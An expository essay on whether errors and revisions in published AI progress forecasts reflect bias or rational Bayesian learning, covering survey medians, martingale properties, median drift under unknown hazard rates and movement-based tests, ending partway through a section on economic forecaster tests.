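# Bias versus learning in published forecasts of AI progress

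## What counts as bias and what counts as learning

Forecasts of AI progress are published statements about when machines will reach some level of ability, or how able they will be by a given date. AI researchers make them in surveys, members of forecasting platforms make them online, and heads of AI companies make them in interviews and essays. Many of these forecasts have been wrong in the same direction, and many forecasters have since changed theirs. Neither fact shows whether the forecasters are bad at forecasting. Someone who keeps missing in the same direction may be making an avoidable mistake, or she may be learning at a reasonable pace about a process that nobody understood when she started.

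The best-known series of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Over those eight years, the date moved 19 years earlier and the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

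The shift in the surveys looks like a response to evidence, but it could also continue an old tendency to place artificial general intelligence (AGI) 15 to 25 years ahead whatever the year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider both explanations and call the question open in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of AGI forecasts for RAND, a US policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it.) They define AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The latest survey medians fit both explanations, since 2047 was 24 years away in 2023 and 2042 was 18 years away in 2024. The 2016 median, 45 years, doesn't fit the old tendency well.

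Forecasters have also revised their dates in different directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, a LessWrong post, charts well-known forecasters' predicted dates for AGI. Most dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, and several then moved later between 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasts, errors and revisions

A forecast is a claim, made on a known date, about an outcome nobody yet knows. Its horizon is the time between that date and the date it concerns. A complete forecast of when something will happen gives a probability for every future year, but published forecasts usually give only one number from that distribution. The median arrival date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely date, and it tends to fall earlier than the median because an event can come decades late but only a few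 years early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeoff, gave a modal forecast. Anyone who scores it as a median will judge it too early more often than the forecasters' beliefs warrant.

Survey medians also depend on analysts' choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the AI Impacts figures are produced. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a continuous curve to each respondent's three points, then combines all the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, so the headline year can change even if no respondent has changed their mind.

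The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. For a date, the date error is the actual date minus the forecast date. A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same thing by the same source. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives 2035 as her median date for some event and expects the best AI system to score 40% on a certain test at the end of 2026. A year later she moves her median date to 2032. The score turns out to be 55%, and the event happens in 2030.

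| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the date | 2032 − 2035 | −3 years | She now expects the event sooner |
| Date error, first forecast | 2030 − 2035 | −5 years | The event came earlier than forecast |
| Date error, revised forecast | 2030 − 2032 | −2 years | Still earlier than forecast, by less |
| Forecast error, test score | 55 − 40 | +15 points | Progress was faster than forecast |

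The signs run in opposite directions. Faster progress than expected gives a negative date error and a positive error on the score.

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known under criteria fixed in advance. (Statisticians also use "resolution" for how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.) Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens: when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. For 50% dates, this means being too early about as often as too late, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* puts it. The share of events that happen before or after their 50% dates is a better check on those dates than the average error, because a few very late arrivals can pull the average above zero even when the forecaster is well calibrated.

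Bias is a nonzero average forecast error that the forecaster could have corrected with information available at the time. Errors are systematic if they share a sign under some condition, such as an investment boom, whether or not anyone could have corrected them. Learning, or rational updating, means changing one's beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, including beliefs about how the process being forecast works. A forecaster who learns this way can make systematic errors for years without being biased.

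### Four explanations for one-sided errors

Bad luck is the null hypothesis, to be kept ahead of any of these explanations until the evidence makes it implausible. One event that arrives before its median date is not evidence against luck, since half of events should arrive early if the medians are well calibrated. Luck becomes a poor explanation if ten unrelated events all fall on the same side of such medians, because the chance of that is 1 in 512. That figure depends heavily on the events being unrelated.

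The most familiar alternative is a fault of judgement, in which the forecaster had the information she needed but misread it. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on a forecasting panel, gives an example from his own record. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points expects the score to rise from 10% to only 12%. This mistake makes forecasts repeatedly too low while scores are far from the ceiling, and he could have fixed it without waiting to see later results.

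Another possibility is that the forecaster never believed the published number. Forecasters have an incentive to publish a different number when erring in one direction hurts them more than erring in the other (economists call this asymmetric loss). A company raising money may prefer an early date, and an official who fears looking foolish may prefer a late one. Sarma and colleagues worry that traders with stakes in AI companies may try to move prices in prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, to influence what the public expects from AI. Markets on distant questions have so few trades that a rich participant could do this. They also observe that the firms investing most in AI are often those that claim the earliest dates, so spending and forecasts can reinforce each other. A forecast published for such reasons is biased even if the forecaster's private belief is excellent.

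Learning about an unknown process can look just like either of these. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend in AI capabilities that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and that he often forecast halfway between the two. In an invented example, the slow trend leads to a score of 30% by the end of next year, the fast trend leads to 70%, and the evidence favours neither, so a forecaster sensibly expects 50%. If the fast trend holds, her forecast is 20 points too low, and she is too low by about the same amount on every similar benchmark. If the slow trend holds, she is 20 points too high on all of them. The errors cancel across the two possible outcomes, but only one outcome occurs, so her record looks terrible either way.

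Todd's record seems to contain both kinds of error, and he says he had corrected both by the end of 2025. This is his own diagnosis after the fact, which is weaker evidence than a test. He also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration. We can't tell from his errors alone whether that was a fault or a fair reading of the evidence in early 2025.

The last explanation is that the process changed, so that even a forecaster who understood the old process perfectly could miss. A possible case comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group worked out that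 AI's own contribution to the research had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Its most aggressive model-based forecast, less than three months old, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

If METR is right, something about how AI progress happens has changed. It is less clear that no forecaster could have anticipated the change, since the model from Lifland and colleagues already allowed AI to speed up AI research but gave a low probability to such a fast speed-up. One could equally say that the group had a poor estimate of a fixed quantity and has now improved it. Lifland and colleagues explore several hypotheses for why their model was wrong and reach no strong conclusion.

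The distinction affects how readers can use a source's past errors. If the source has a stable fault of judgement, a reader can make its next forecast more accurate by adding its average past error. If an incentive causes the errors, that correction works only while the incentive lasts. If the forecaster has already learned from the errors, the same correction would make the forecast worse by adjusting for them twice. And if the process has changed, past errors may be of very little use in predicting new ones.

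### Why AI is a hard case

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but nobody can score a forecast of AGI because AGI is, as Sarma and colleagues stress, a one-time event that has not occurred. Forecasters have built up records on short-term, well-specified questions, but good calibration on those does not guarantee good calibration on a vague event decades away. Researchers can therefore study how forecasters revise their AGI forecasts, but not how wrong those forecasts are.

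Researchers disagree even about whether AGI has already occurred. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports an online survey of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026, in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The sample is small, and the survey is weak evidence. Still, if a fifth of respondents think AGI has already arrived, two careful people could disagree about whether the same forecaster's date was too early or too late.

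Whether a forecast counts as biased depends largely on how the predicted event is defined. The AI Impacts survey asks some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, and the second group tends to give much later dates, as the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes. In the December 2024 wave, the medians were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for machines being able to automate every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, the difference between the two events alone can hardly explain a 56-year gap, and Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why it is so large. At least one of the medians will be badly wrong, and whether the surveyed researchers' forecasts seem too early or too late may depend on which median a critic picks.

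The same label can also mean different things in different studies. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, "HLMI" meant a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than beating humans at every task. A chart that plots their survey and the AI Impacts surveys as one trend therefore combines forecasts of different events. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the forecasting platform Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions. Sarma and colleagues consider its definition less demanding than many common ones.

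The respondents also change between surveys. For the December 2024 wave, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of the replies. These respondents need not include the people who answered in 2016, so the move from 2061 to 2042 is a revision only in a loose sense. It may reflect researchers changing their minds or a change in who works in the field. Questioning the same panel repeatedly avoids this problem.

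The outcomes of different questions also depend on each other. One breakthrough in how developers train models can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science in the same year, and bring forward company revenues. Ten forecasts that all miss low after such a shock are closer to one observation than to ten, so the 1 in 512 figure above no longer applies. Forecasters also talk to each other. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They add that forecasts affect what they predict, since an early date can attract money and talent that make it come true.

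### Timeline forecasts and capability forecasts

A timeline forecast predicts when a given event will happen, such as machines becoming able to do every task. A capability forecast predicts how capable AI will be on a given date, such as the best score on a particular test at the end of next year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth wave of a panel survey, in which panelists gave both dates for AGI and forecasts of near-term progress on METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that used capability questions for a single year.

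Capability forecasts are the easier kind to score. All the questions about the end of 2026 resolve at the same time, whether progress was fast or slow, and each yields a forecast error. The main problem is that many tests have a maximum score. A forecast of 95% can be 95 points too high but only 5 points too low, so near the top of the scale the size of an error is a poor measure of how far progress has exceeded expectations.

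Outcomes of timeline forecasts come in a biased order, because the events that happen early are observed first. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a perfectly calibrated median of 2032, any that have happened by 2028 came before the median. Every recorded date error is then negative, and the forecaster seems to have predicted dates that were too late. Counting only predictions whose dates have passed without the event makes every forecaster look too optimistic instead. A fair test has to include the unresolved cases.

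Critics can start checking a forecast long before the event arrives if the forecaster has published more than a median. A forecast of "20% by 2028, 50% by 2035" can be partly checked at the end of 2028, whether or not the event has happened. Critics can also track how the probabilities change from one revision to the next.

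## How a rational forecaster's dates and probabilities move

A forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect her probability for an event to rise or fall on average. If she expected a rise, she would already have reason to think the event more likely than she says. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam this year, and a developer is about to publish trial results. She thinks there is a 40% chance of good results, which would raise her probability to 60%, and a 60% chance of bad ones, which would lower it to 10%. Her possible future probabilities average 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, which is her probability today.

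The general proof is short. Call the event A and the possible pieces of evidence e₁, e₂ and so on, exactly one of which she will see. She expects to see eᵢ with probability P(eᵢ), and after seeing it she will believe A with probability P(A | eᵢ). Her expected future probability is therefore

Σ P(eᵢ) × P(A | eᵢ) = Σ P(A and eᵢ) = P(A).

Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value is always its present value, so a Bayesian's probabilities form a martingale.

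The expectation in this proof is the forecaster's own, so someone who knows more than she does may be able to predict which way her forecast will move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that if a person starts from a mistaken probability and then updates perfectly, her beliefs will drift on average towards the probability she should have started with. Critics who look back at old AI forecasts know more than the forecaster did, so they can see a drift that she could not have foreseen.

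### Predictable moves in one direction

The martingale property means that a rational forecaster's expected change is zero, but many people take it to mean that the next move is as likely to be up as down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in a Facebook post that other people update slowly in directions he could have predicted years before. A better Bayesian, he wrote, would jump ahead early and afterwards live "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. Metaculus's average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Researchers sometimes use the same loose wording. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests how AI agents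 update, gives the correct formal definition of a martingale but explains it as an inability to predict the direction of one's next update.

Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a rational forecaster can often predict which way her probability will move. The martingale property requires only that her expected future probability, averaged over all the outcomes she considers possible, equal her current one. She can expect a small fall nearly every time, as long as she also expects occasional rises large enough to balance the falls.

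On questions with a deadline, a rational forecaster's probability often falls as time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an event will happen within ten years and thinks the hazard rate is constant. After one year without the event, only nine years remain, and her probability should be 18.2%. At the start, she can therefore be 97.8% confident that she will lower her probability by 1.8 points over the next year. The remaining 2.2% is the chance that the event happens in that year and her probability jumps by 80 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall and the jump cancel exactly. If she went straight to 0% in anticipation of the likely fall, she would be overconfident.

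Lewis extends the argument to questions where time passing is not itself evidence. In January 2022 he might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who believes this expects later news to favour Macron more often than not, because news mostly points towards the eventual result. In Lewis's illustration, favourable news raises the probability to 63% and unfavourable news lowers it to 54%. For these to average 60%, favourable news must have a two-in-three chance, so the forecaster will probably move up. Lewis thinks a symmetric random walk is appropriate only in special cases, such as a belief near 50% or a quantity with a roughly normal distribution.

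The drift is stronger in hindsight. If Macron is in fact going to win, the chance that the next piece of news is favourable rises from 67% to 70%, and the forecaster's average next probability is 60.3%. Each step is tiny, but together the steps have to bring the probability to 100% by the time he wins. Anyone who studies only events that happened will therefore find probabilities that climbed, even if every forecaster was a perfect Bayesian. The same problem affects judgements about AI forecasts after several years of fast progress.

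Lewis concludes that predictable updating is an unreliable sign of irrationality. It is still some evidence of sluggishness, because a sluggish forecaster takes in only part of each piece of news at first and the rest later, so she will produce long runs of updates in one direction more often than a Bayesian will. If she produces them twice as often, and a reader initially thought sluggishness and good updating were equally likely, seeing such a run should raise the reader's probability of sluggishness from 50% to 67%. The factor of two is invented, and it should be much closer to one for a question with a deadline, where a Bayesian would also lower her probability month after month. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore has some merit when a forecaster's drift is larger than the structure of her question can explain.

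Calibration is a better check. A sluggish forecaster's probabilities are too moderate, so events she gives an 80% chance will happen more than 80% of the time. Lewis adds that the problem should grow as the forecaster revises, because each revision leaves out a bit more of the news. Her first forecasts may be well calibrated and her fifth badly underconfident. A critic needs many resolved questions from the same forecaster to detect this. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters tend to do the opposite and overreact to recent news.

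He also warns against trusting someone merely because the crowd keeps moving towards her position. Suppose the consensus gives a well-calibrated 90% on each of ten questions, while a rival gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the consensus climbs towards the rival, so she seems to have been ahead each time. But she also gave 99% to the tenth event, which didn't happen. Her Brier score, which measures the squared distance between probabilities and outcomes, is 0.196, worse than the consensus score of 0.180 (lower is better). A person who claims to have foreseen the shortening of AI timelines should also be judged on the questions where she moved early and was wrong.

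### Why a median date can recede every year

The martingale property holds for probabilities and expected values, but not for medians. Most published timelines are probably medians. The mean is an awkward alternative because it is undefined if there is any chance that AGI will never arrive, as the LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline* explains.

The simplest case is an event with a constant and known hazard rate λ. The chance that it has not happened after t years is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to one half gives the median wait:

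median wait = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.693/λ.

If the hazard rate is 3.47% every year, the median remaining wait is always 20 years, however long the forecaster has already waited. In 2000 her median date is 2020. If nothing has happened by 2010, it is 2030, although she has made no mistake and has not changed her mind. Radioactive decay follows the same rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the same mathematics to describe how AI agents fail on long tasks, and notes that only an exponential curve gives the same median remaining time from every starting point.

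The forecaster expects her median date to recede even after counting the cases where the event happens and the date stops receding. In the example, there is a 3.4% chance that the event arrives in the first year, so that an actual date in 2000 replaces the forecast of 2020. Otherwise the median moves to 2021. The probability-weighted average of these dates is about 0.3 years later than 2020, so the median is not a martingale. Her mean date, 28.9 years after the start, has no such drift.

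An AI researcher who has said "20 years away" for decades could therefore be rational, but only if she were sure of the hazard rate, and nobody has good grounds for being sure of the rate for AGI. If she is unsure, she should lower her estimate of the rate as decades pass without AGI.

### What waiting teaches about an unknown hazard

A convenient way to describe uncertainty about λ is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/β, and a larger α means less uncertainty relative to that average. The density at each value of λ is proportional to

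λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ).

If τ years pass without the event, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of the hazard rate λ by e^(−λτ), the probability of waiting that long if the hazard rate is λ. The result is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−(β+τ)λ), which is another gamma distribution with β + τ in place of β. The average hazard rate therefore falls from α/β to α/(β + τ).

To get the median remaining wait, average the chance of surviving another m years over all the values of λ. This gives ((β + τ)/(β + τ + m))^α. Setting it equal to one half and solving for m gives

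m = (β + τ)(2^(1/α) − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 20, the last factor is 1 and the median remaining wait is simply 20 + τ years. A forecaster who starts in 2000 and sees nothing happen should publish these dates:

| Year of forecast | Average hazard rate | Median remaining wait | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5.0% a year | 20 years | 2020 |
| 2010 | 3.3% a year | 30 years | 2040 |
| 2020 | 2.5% a year | 40 years | 2060 |

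Her date moves two years later for every year that passes, one year because she has waited that long and one because she has lowered her estimate of the hazard rate. In general, the date moves 2^(1/α) years later per year. This is 1.41 years when α is 2 and 1.07 when α is 10, and it approaches 1, the constant-hazard case, as she becomes certain of the rate.

Her probabilities have the martingale property. In 2000 she gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2020. She also gives a one-third chance of arrival by 2010, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a two-thirds chance of no arrival by then, which would lower it to 25%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 50%, the same as her original probability. A critic who sees only the dates 2020, 2040 and 2060 might reasonably think she is making excuses.

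Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this pattern is quite general. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. Ord shows that a constant or even a rising hazard rate can produce it if we don't know how large that rate is, although people often suppose that the rate must fall over time.

Forecasters have applied a model like this to AGI. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from how long people have tried to build AGI and how many researchers and how much computing power they have used. It then updates on the fact that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the basic form of the model, in which each calendar year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. This is the yearly version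 of the calculation above.

### How progress pulls the date earlier

The forecaster in the table learned only that the event had not happened. Real forecasters also see partial successes. Suppose she believes that certain milestones on the way to AGI arrive at the same unknown rate λ as AGI itself. This is a strong assumption, but it keeps the mathematics simple. Each milestone multiplies her distribution by another λ, so k milestones turn α into α + k, and her median remaining wait becomes

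m = (β + τ)(2^(1/(α+k)) − 1).

With no milestones between 2000 and 2010, her date in 2010 is 2040, as before. With one milestone, it is 2022, which is still slightly later than the 2020 she started with, although her remaining wait has fallen from 20 years in 2000 to 12.4 in 2010. With two, it is about 2018, earlier than her original date.

Growth in spending can have a similar effect. If a trial is a fixed amount of research effort or computing power instead of a calendar year, a spending boom fits more trials into each year. If the boom is larger than the forecaster had expected, her median date can move earlier even if her estimated chance of success per trial falls.

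Waiting alone can never move a median date earlier, because it rules out only the earliest dates. The move from 2061 to 2042 in the AI Impacts surveys therefore needs another explanation, such as unexpectedly fast progress, a corrected mistake or the change in who answered. A long run of moves towards earlier dates is also compatible with learning. A forecaster who is unsure whether progress will follow a slow trend or a fast one, as Todd was in early 2025, will keep moving her date earlier for a while if the fast trend holds. But she can't rationally publish a date while confidently expecting to move it earlier.

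### Testing a series of probabilities

A critic usually doesn't know what evidence a forecaster saw or what she should have concluded from it. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that requires neither. It compares how much the forecaster changes her mind with how much certainty she gains.

They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability. Going from 40% to 60% and back makes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 of movement. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, take one revision from p to q. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is

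(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale property, the average of q is p, so this expression averages zero. Adding up many revisions gives the result for a longer period. If the question eventually resolves, no uncertainty remains, so expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

In one example, a person watches two fair coins land one after the other and states the probability that both are heads. She starts at 25%.

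| Coins | Her probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, and their movement averages 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4. The average would be the same with any other source of news for someone who starts at 25% and ends up certain, whether she learns the answer all at once or through many small hints.

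Because movement can't be negative, a known average limits how often it can be very large. For a single stream of beliefs that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, average movement is 0.25, so movement can reach 5 at most 5% of the time. A critic who sees movement of 5 or more can reject Bayesian updating at the 95% confidence level. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by using a limit on the variance of movement, and to 2.065 with a longer proof. Numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Even reaching 1.31 would take roughly five moves between 25% and 75%, or 131 separate revisions of 10 points each.

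No such test can show that a single stream of forecasts moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with the same small chance of a gaffe every day. An observer starts at 50% and raises her probability slightly after each quiet day. Half the time the politician never makes a gaffe, and she reaches 100% in steps so small that total movement is close to zero. She looks sluggish even though she is rational. This supports Lewis's side of the argument, since rational observers of the politician should show slow, predictable drift.

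With many streams it is possible to test for sluggishness, but a test without assumptions about the source of the news needs a lot of data. Two hundred independent streams starting at 50% should have a combined movement of about 50, with a 95% range of 14.6 to 85.4. Twenty streams give no lower limit. Augenblick and Rabin's main test is less conservative. It averages movement minus uncertainty reduction over all revisions and checks whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. They recommend it only for data with a total movement of at least 3.

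The test is good at separating faulty updating from a bad starting point. In one set of simulations with 100 belief streams, it detected underreaction to news 63% of the time. When people updated perfectly but started at 60% instead of the correct 50%, it flagged them only 6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A simpler test, which checks whether beliefs drift up or down on average, detected underreaction 8% of the time and flagged the perfect updaters with the wrong starting point 52% of the time. A critic who finds that AI forecasters have drifted towards earlier dates may well have found only that they started in the wrong place.

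The test can also miss faults in updating. A revision that starts from exactly 50% always gives an average of zero, however badly the person updates. Overreaction early in a stream can hide underreaction later, so *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) checks whether excess movement changes as the resolution date approaches. Random error in the recorded probabilities also adds movement unrelated to news. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects for this noise when it applies the test to AI agents. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related test on language models' answers to questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket.

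### Do forecasters move too much?

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to a large forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2014. Its organisers recruited volunteers through scientific societies, research centres and alumni associations, and asked them for probabilities of geopolitical events. The volunteers chose their own questions and could update whenever they liked. They were paid for taking part but not for accuracy. The data contain 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people about 291 events. Most people did not record a final 0% or 100% once the answer was known, so Augenblick and Rabin added that final value.

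On average, these forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. The gap was about four times its standard error, even after allowing for the same news reaching many people at once. About 64% of the forecasters showed excess movement. This seems to be a fairly stable personal trait, since those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.23 for all forecasters and 0.71 for those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

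Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the result. For random reporting errors to produce this much excess movement, people's stated probabilities would have to miss their real beliefs by a standard deviation of 13 percentage points when those beliefs were at 50%. The excess rises from 20% to 32% without the final answers added at the end of each stream.

The same test gave different results elsewhere. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much during sports matches, but only 1.2% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The baseball site FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from past games in a similar position, and its estimates moved about 7% too little. A forecaster can be well calibrated without updating sensibly, or the reverse, so teams that FanGraphs puts at 70% may well still win 70% of the time.

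The geopolitical result counts against the assumption that forecasters are generally slow to update. If anything, these volunteers changed their minds too readily, as Lewis guessed. I would hesitate to extend this to AGI forecasts, because the volunteers answered questions that resolved within a few years and attracted regular news, and an average over many questions can hide slow updating on some of them. Laboratory experiments find both overreaction and underreaction, depending on the kind of news.

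### Why a series of dates cannot settle the matter

All of this works because probabilities have a fixed scale. A move from 1% to 99% is very large for any forecaster on any question, but expected values have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however volatile, some source of news would make a Bayesian produce exactly that series with a probability as close to 100% as one likes.

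Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. A Bayesian would almost never do this if the outcome could only be 0 or 1, but she might if it could be plus or minus ten billion. Each time she is at 0.99, she may have a minute chance of learning that the outcome is plus ten billion, so to keep her average at 0.99 she must move down in all the other cases. At 0.01, she may have a minute chance of learning that it is minus ten billion, so she nearly always moves back up. An observer who sees only the bouncing can't know about the enormous outcomes that were possible but never occurred.

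The same reasoning applies to dates. A forecaster can move her mean arrival date one year earlier every year for ten years without being sluggish. Suppose that each year she had a 99.9% chance of moving the date one year earlier and a 0.1% chance of discovering an obstacle that would move it 999 years later. Her expected revision was then zero every year, and she had a 99% chance of moving the date earlier ten times in a row. One may doubt that she believed this, but her published dates don't rule it out.

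A published series of dates without distributions therefore cannot show that a forecaster updated irrationally. This limit applies to the medians of the AI Impacts surveys and to most of the timelines that individuals have given in interviews. Medians are harder to test than means because they need not form a martingale even when the scale is known.

If the forecaster also states her uncertainty, her revisions can be tested. For expected values, Augenblick and Rabin show that expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in variance. If she gives a mean date with a standard deviation of 10 years, her variance is 100, so the squares of her later revisions should add up to about 100 on average by the time the event happens. The squares of ten 10-year revisions would add up to 1,000, and a Bayesian would have at most a 10% chance of moving that much. Agreed limits on the possible dates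 also allow a test, but a weaker one. If the event must come between 2025 and 2125 and the forecast is 2045, expected squared movement can be as high as 80 × 20 = 1,600.

A probability for a fixed date, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, is easier to test because it has a built-in scale and is a martingale. But a handful of revisions rarely proves anything. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and moves over four years to 25%, 15%, 35% and 30%. Her movement so far, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.075. If AGI then arrives by the deadline, the final jump to 100% adds 0.49 and brings the total to 0.565, well below the cutoff of 1.64 for a single stream that starts at 10%.

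## Tests on economic forecasters, and why learning can fail them

There is much more data for judging economic forecasters than AI forecasters. Since 1968, a quarterly panel now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters has predicted US growth, inflation and unemployment up to a year ahead, so researchers can compare hundreds of forecasts with their outcomes. Yet these professionals fail many standard tests of rationality. Recent work shows that a perfect Bayesian could fail the same tests for decades, although economists have traditionally concluded from such failures that forecasters misuse their information.

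### Five standard tests

In the equations below, y is the outcome and F is the latest forecast of it. F′ is the previous forecast of the same outcome, and F″ is the one before that. The error e is y − F, and e₀ is the most recent error the forecaster knew about when she made F. For each test, a researcher collects many forecasts and finds the α and β that fit them best. The remainder u is what the equation leaves unexplained.

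| Test | Equation | Rational forecaster | Meaning of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | e = α + u | α = 0 | α above 0: outcomes are higher than forecast on average |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz | y = α + βF + u | α = 0, β = 1 | β below 1: differences between forecasts are larger than the differences in outcomes they predict |
| Autocorrelation | e = α + βe₀ + u | α = 0, β = 0 | β above 0: errors tend to repeat |
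| Nordhaus | F − F′ = α + β(F′ − F″) + u | α = 0, β = 0 | β above 0: revisions tend to continue in the same direction |
| Coibion–Gorodnichenko | e = α + β(F − F′) + u | α = 0, β = 0 | β above 0: underreaction; β below 0: overreaction |

*The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) introduced the regression of outcomes on forecasts. According to *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement* (Clements, 2022), the main attraction of this test is that a forecaster certainly knew her own forecast, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what else she knew. But she can pass the test with very little information. Suppose growth depends on its values in the last two quarters and she looks only at the last one. She passes if she gives that value the right weight, even though her forecasts are less accurate than they could be.

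Forecast errors can be autocorrelated because the forecasts cover overlapping periods. Someone who makes one-year forecasts in January and April doesn't know her January error in April, and nine months of shared news will make the two errors similar. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested only errors that the forecasters could have known about at the time. He studied 79 people who had each answered at least 12 quarterly surveys between 1968 and 1979. Their errors repeated very often for inflation and much less often for economic growth.

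Nordhaus's test applies the martingale property to expected values. If a forecaster's revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, she should have made the first one larger. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices.

The last regression, from the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, tests whether forecasters revise their forecasts far enough. A positive slope means that after forecasters raise a forecast, the outcome still tends to be higher than the new forecast, while a negative slope means they tend to raise it too far.

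In an invented example, a forecaster predicts the best AI score on each of six tests and revises each prediction once before the result is known.

| Test | First forecast | Revised forecast | Outcome | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 45 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | 50 | 54 | 55 | +4 | +1 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 41 | +6 | +5 |
| 4 | 44 | 52 | 57 | +8 | +5 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 0 | +1 |
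| 6 | 35 | 39 | 42 | +4 | +3 |

Her mean error is 18/6 = 3 points. The standard error is about 0.73, so the mean is roughly four standard errors above zero. If the six results are independent, luck is a poor explanation.

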